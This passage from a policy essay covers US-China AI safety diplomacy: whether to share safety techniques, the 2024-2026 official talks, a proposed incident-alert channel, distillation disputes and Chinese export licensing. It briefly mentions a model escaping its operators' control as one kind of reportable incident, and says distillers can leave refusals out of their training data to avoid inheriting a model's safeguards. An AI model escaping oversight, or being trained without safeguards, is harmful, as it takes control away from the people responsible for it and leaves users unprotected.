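Opponents of sharing argue that any useful help also narrows the American lead. Supporters usually reply that skilled Chinese researchers will find most techniques themselves, and RAND concedes that "hoarding insights may simply delay their discovery". But it adds that a lead of "even just months" could matter, especially if progress at the leading laboratories speeds up greatly.

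If Chinese researchers would discover a technique six months later anyway, sharing it now makes Chinese models safer for those six months and reduces the US lead by up to six months. Sharing is worthwhile for techniques that prevent disasters and add little to a model's abilities, but not for those that add a lot to its abilities and do little to prevent disasters. RAND's concern about faster progress does not settle the matter, because unsafe Chinese models would also be more dangerous during those six months if they were improving quickly.

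In July 2026 former American officials made a different case for AI safety talks, arguing that they would help the United States learn about China's progress and weaknesses (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). The nuclear record supports this argument. American officials left the French talks reassured about French warheads, and visits to China revealed that its warheads apparently lacked insensitive explosive. But the argument appeared in a Hong Kong newspaper, where Chinese officials can read it, and it gives them a reason to send people who know little.

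### Official talks and barriers to sharing

The American and Chinese governments held their first dedicated talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, according to Bucknall and colleagues. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had recommended seeking such a commitment in 2021, when Chinese participants in unofficial meetings were reluctant to make it. Neither country can check that the other is keeping its word. The commission had expected this but still thought the promise useful, because a country that believes its rivals have not automated their launches has less reason to automate its own.

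Donald Trump and Xi agreed at their Beijing summit in May 2026 to start a new round of talks on AI safety, as Chow reported. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng discussed the subject in New York that September. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, reported that they agreed to continue the talks. The two sides proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threatened national security. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) gives the official Chinese account, describing the exchanges as candid and constructive and placing them within trade consultations.

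Within a week, the US and Chinese governments had announced a communication channel and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with a round of talks in November, according to the Reuters report in Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026). On 11 November, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reported that Bessent had said the dialogue had begun. Six days later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the November talks as due. Bessent wanted each side to be able to warn the other promptly of serious incidents involving its models. Neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning.

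The plan is close to what RAND recommended, and it doesn't require either country to explain how its models work. Its weakness is that a government can use it only by admitting a failure. After the Chernobyl explosion in 1986, the Soviet Union kept silent for two days, until Swedish instruments had detected the radiation. An AI failure may leave no such trace abroad, so a government could more easily hope that nobody would notice.

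Bucknall and colleagues recommend that the two sides also agree on what counts as an incident, how serious one must be to report, and what information goes to whom. Agreement is harder because *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", an ambiguity that also confused the discussions of coded locks. An American official might expect a warning about a model that had escaped its operators' control, while a Chinese counterpart might be thinking of a cyberattack or a data leak. If trade officials run the channel alone, they may be unable to explain a technical warning.

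Unofficial contact continued alongside the official talks. The Venice meeting was part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series whose participants have issued several joint statements. In October 2026, experts at the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, discussed practical steps for the two governments, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026) announced another Brookings discussion, on 23 November, about the official dialogue and the emergency channel.

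Lim and Kok reported that the official talks went ahead despite accusations of AI theft. In 1999, by contrast, the Cox report helped to end contact between weapons scientists. American complaints of AI theft often concern distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

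Distillation also weakens the case for guarding training methods closely. A Chinese company can acquire some of an American model's abilities by training on its answers, without stealing its weights or meeting its engineers. Outsiders cannot easily measure how much Chinese developers gain this way. Developers can leave the model's refusals out of their training data, so they need not acquire its safeguards along with its abilities. Even so, accusations of distillation make it politically harder for Washington to approve any programme that would teach Chinese companies how to train models, including how to train them to be safe.

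China has its own legal barrier. In August 2020 it added several AI technologies, including software that recommends content to users, to its list of technologies that companies need a licence to export. The US government was then pressing the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, and the change gave the Chinese government a say in any sale that included the recommendation software.

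A Chinese engineer might also need a licence to explain an unpublished training method to an American, if officials decided that the catalogue covered it. Most of the legal obstacles to sharing nuclear locks with China were American, but a Chinese law could now block an AI safety exchange that Washington had approved.
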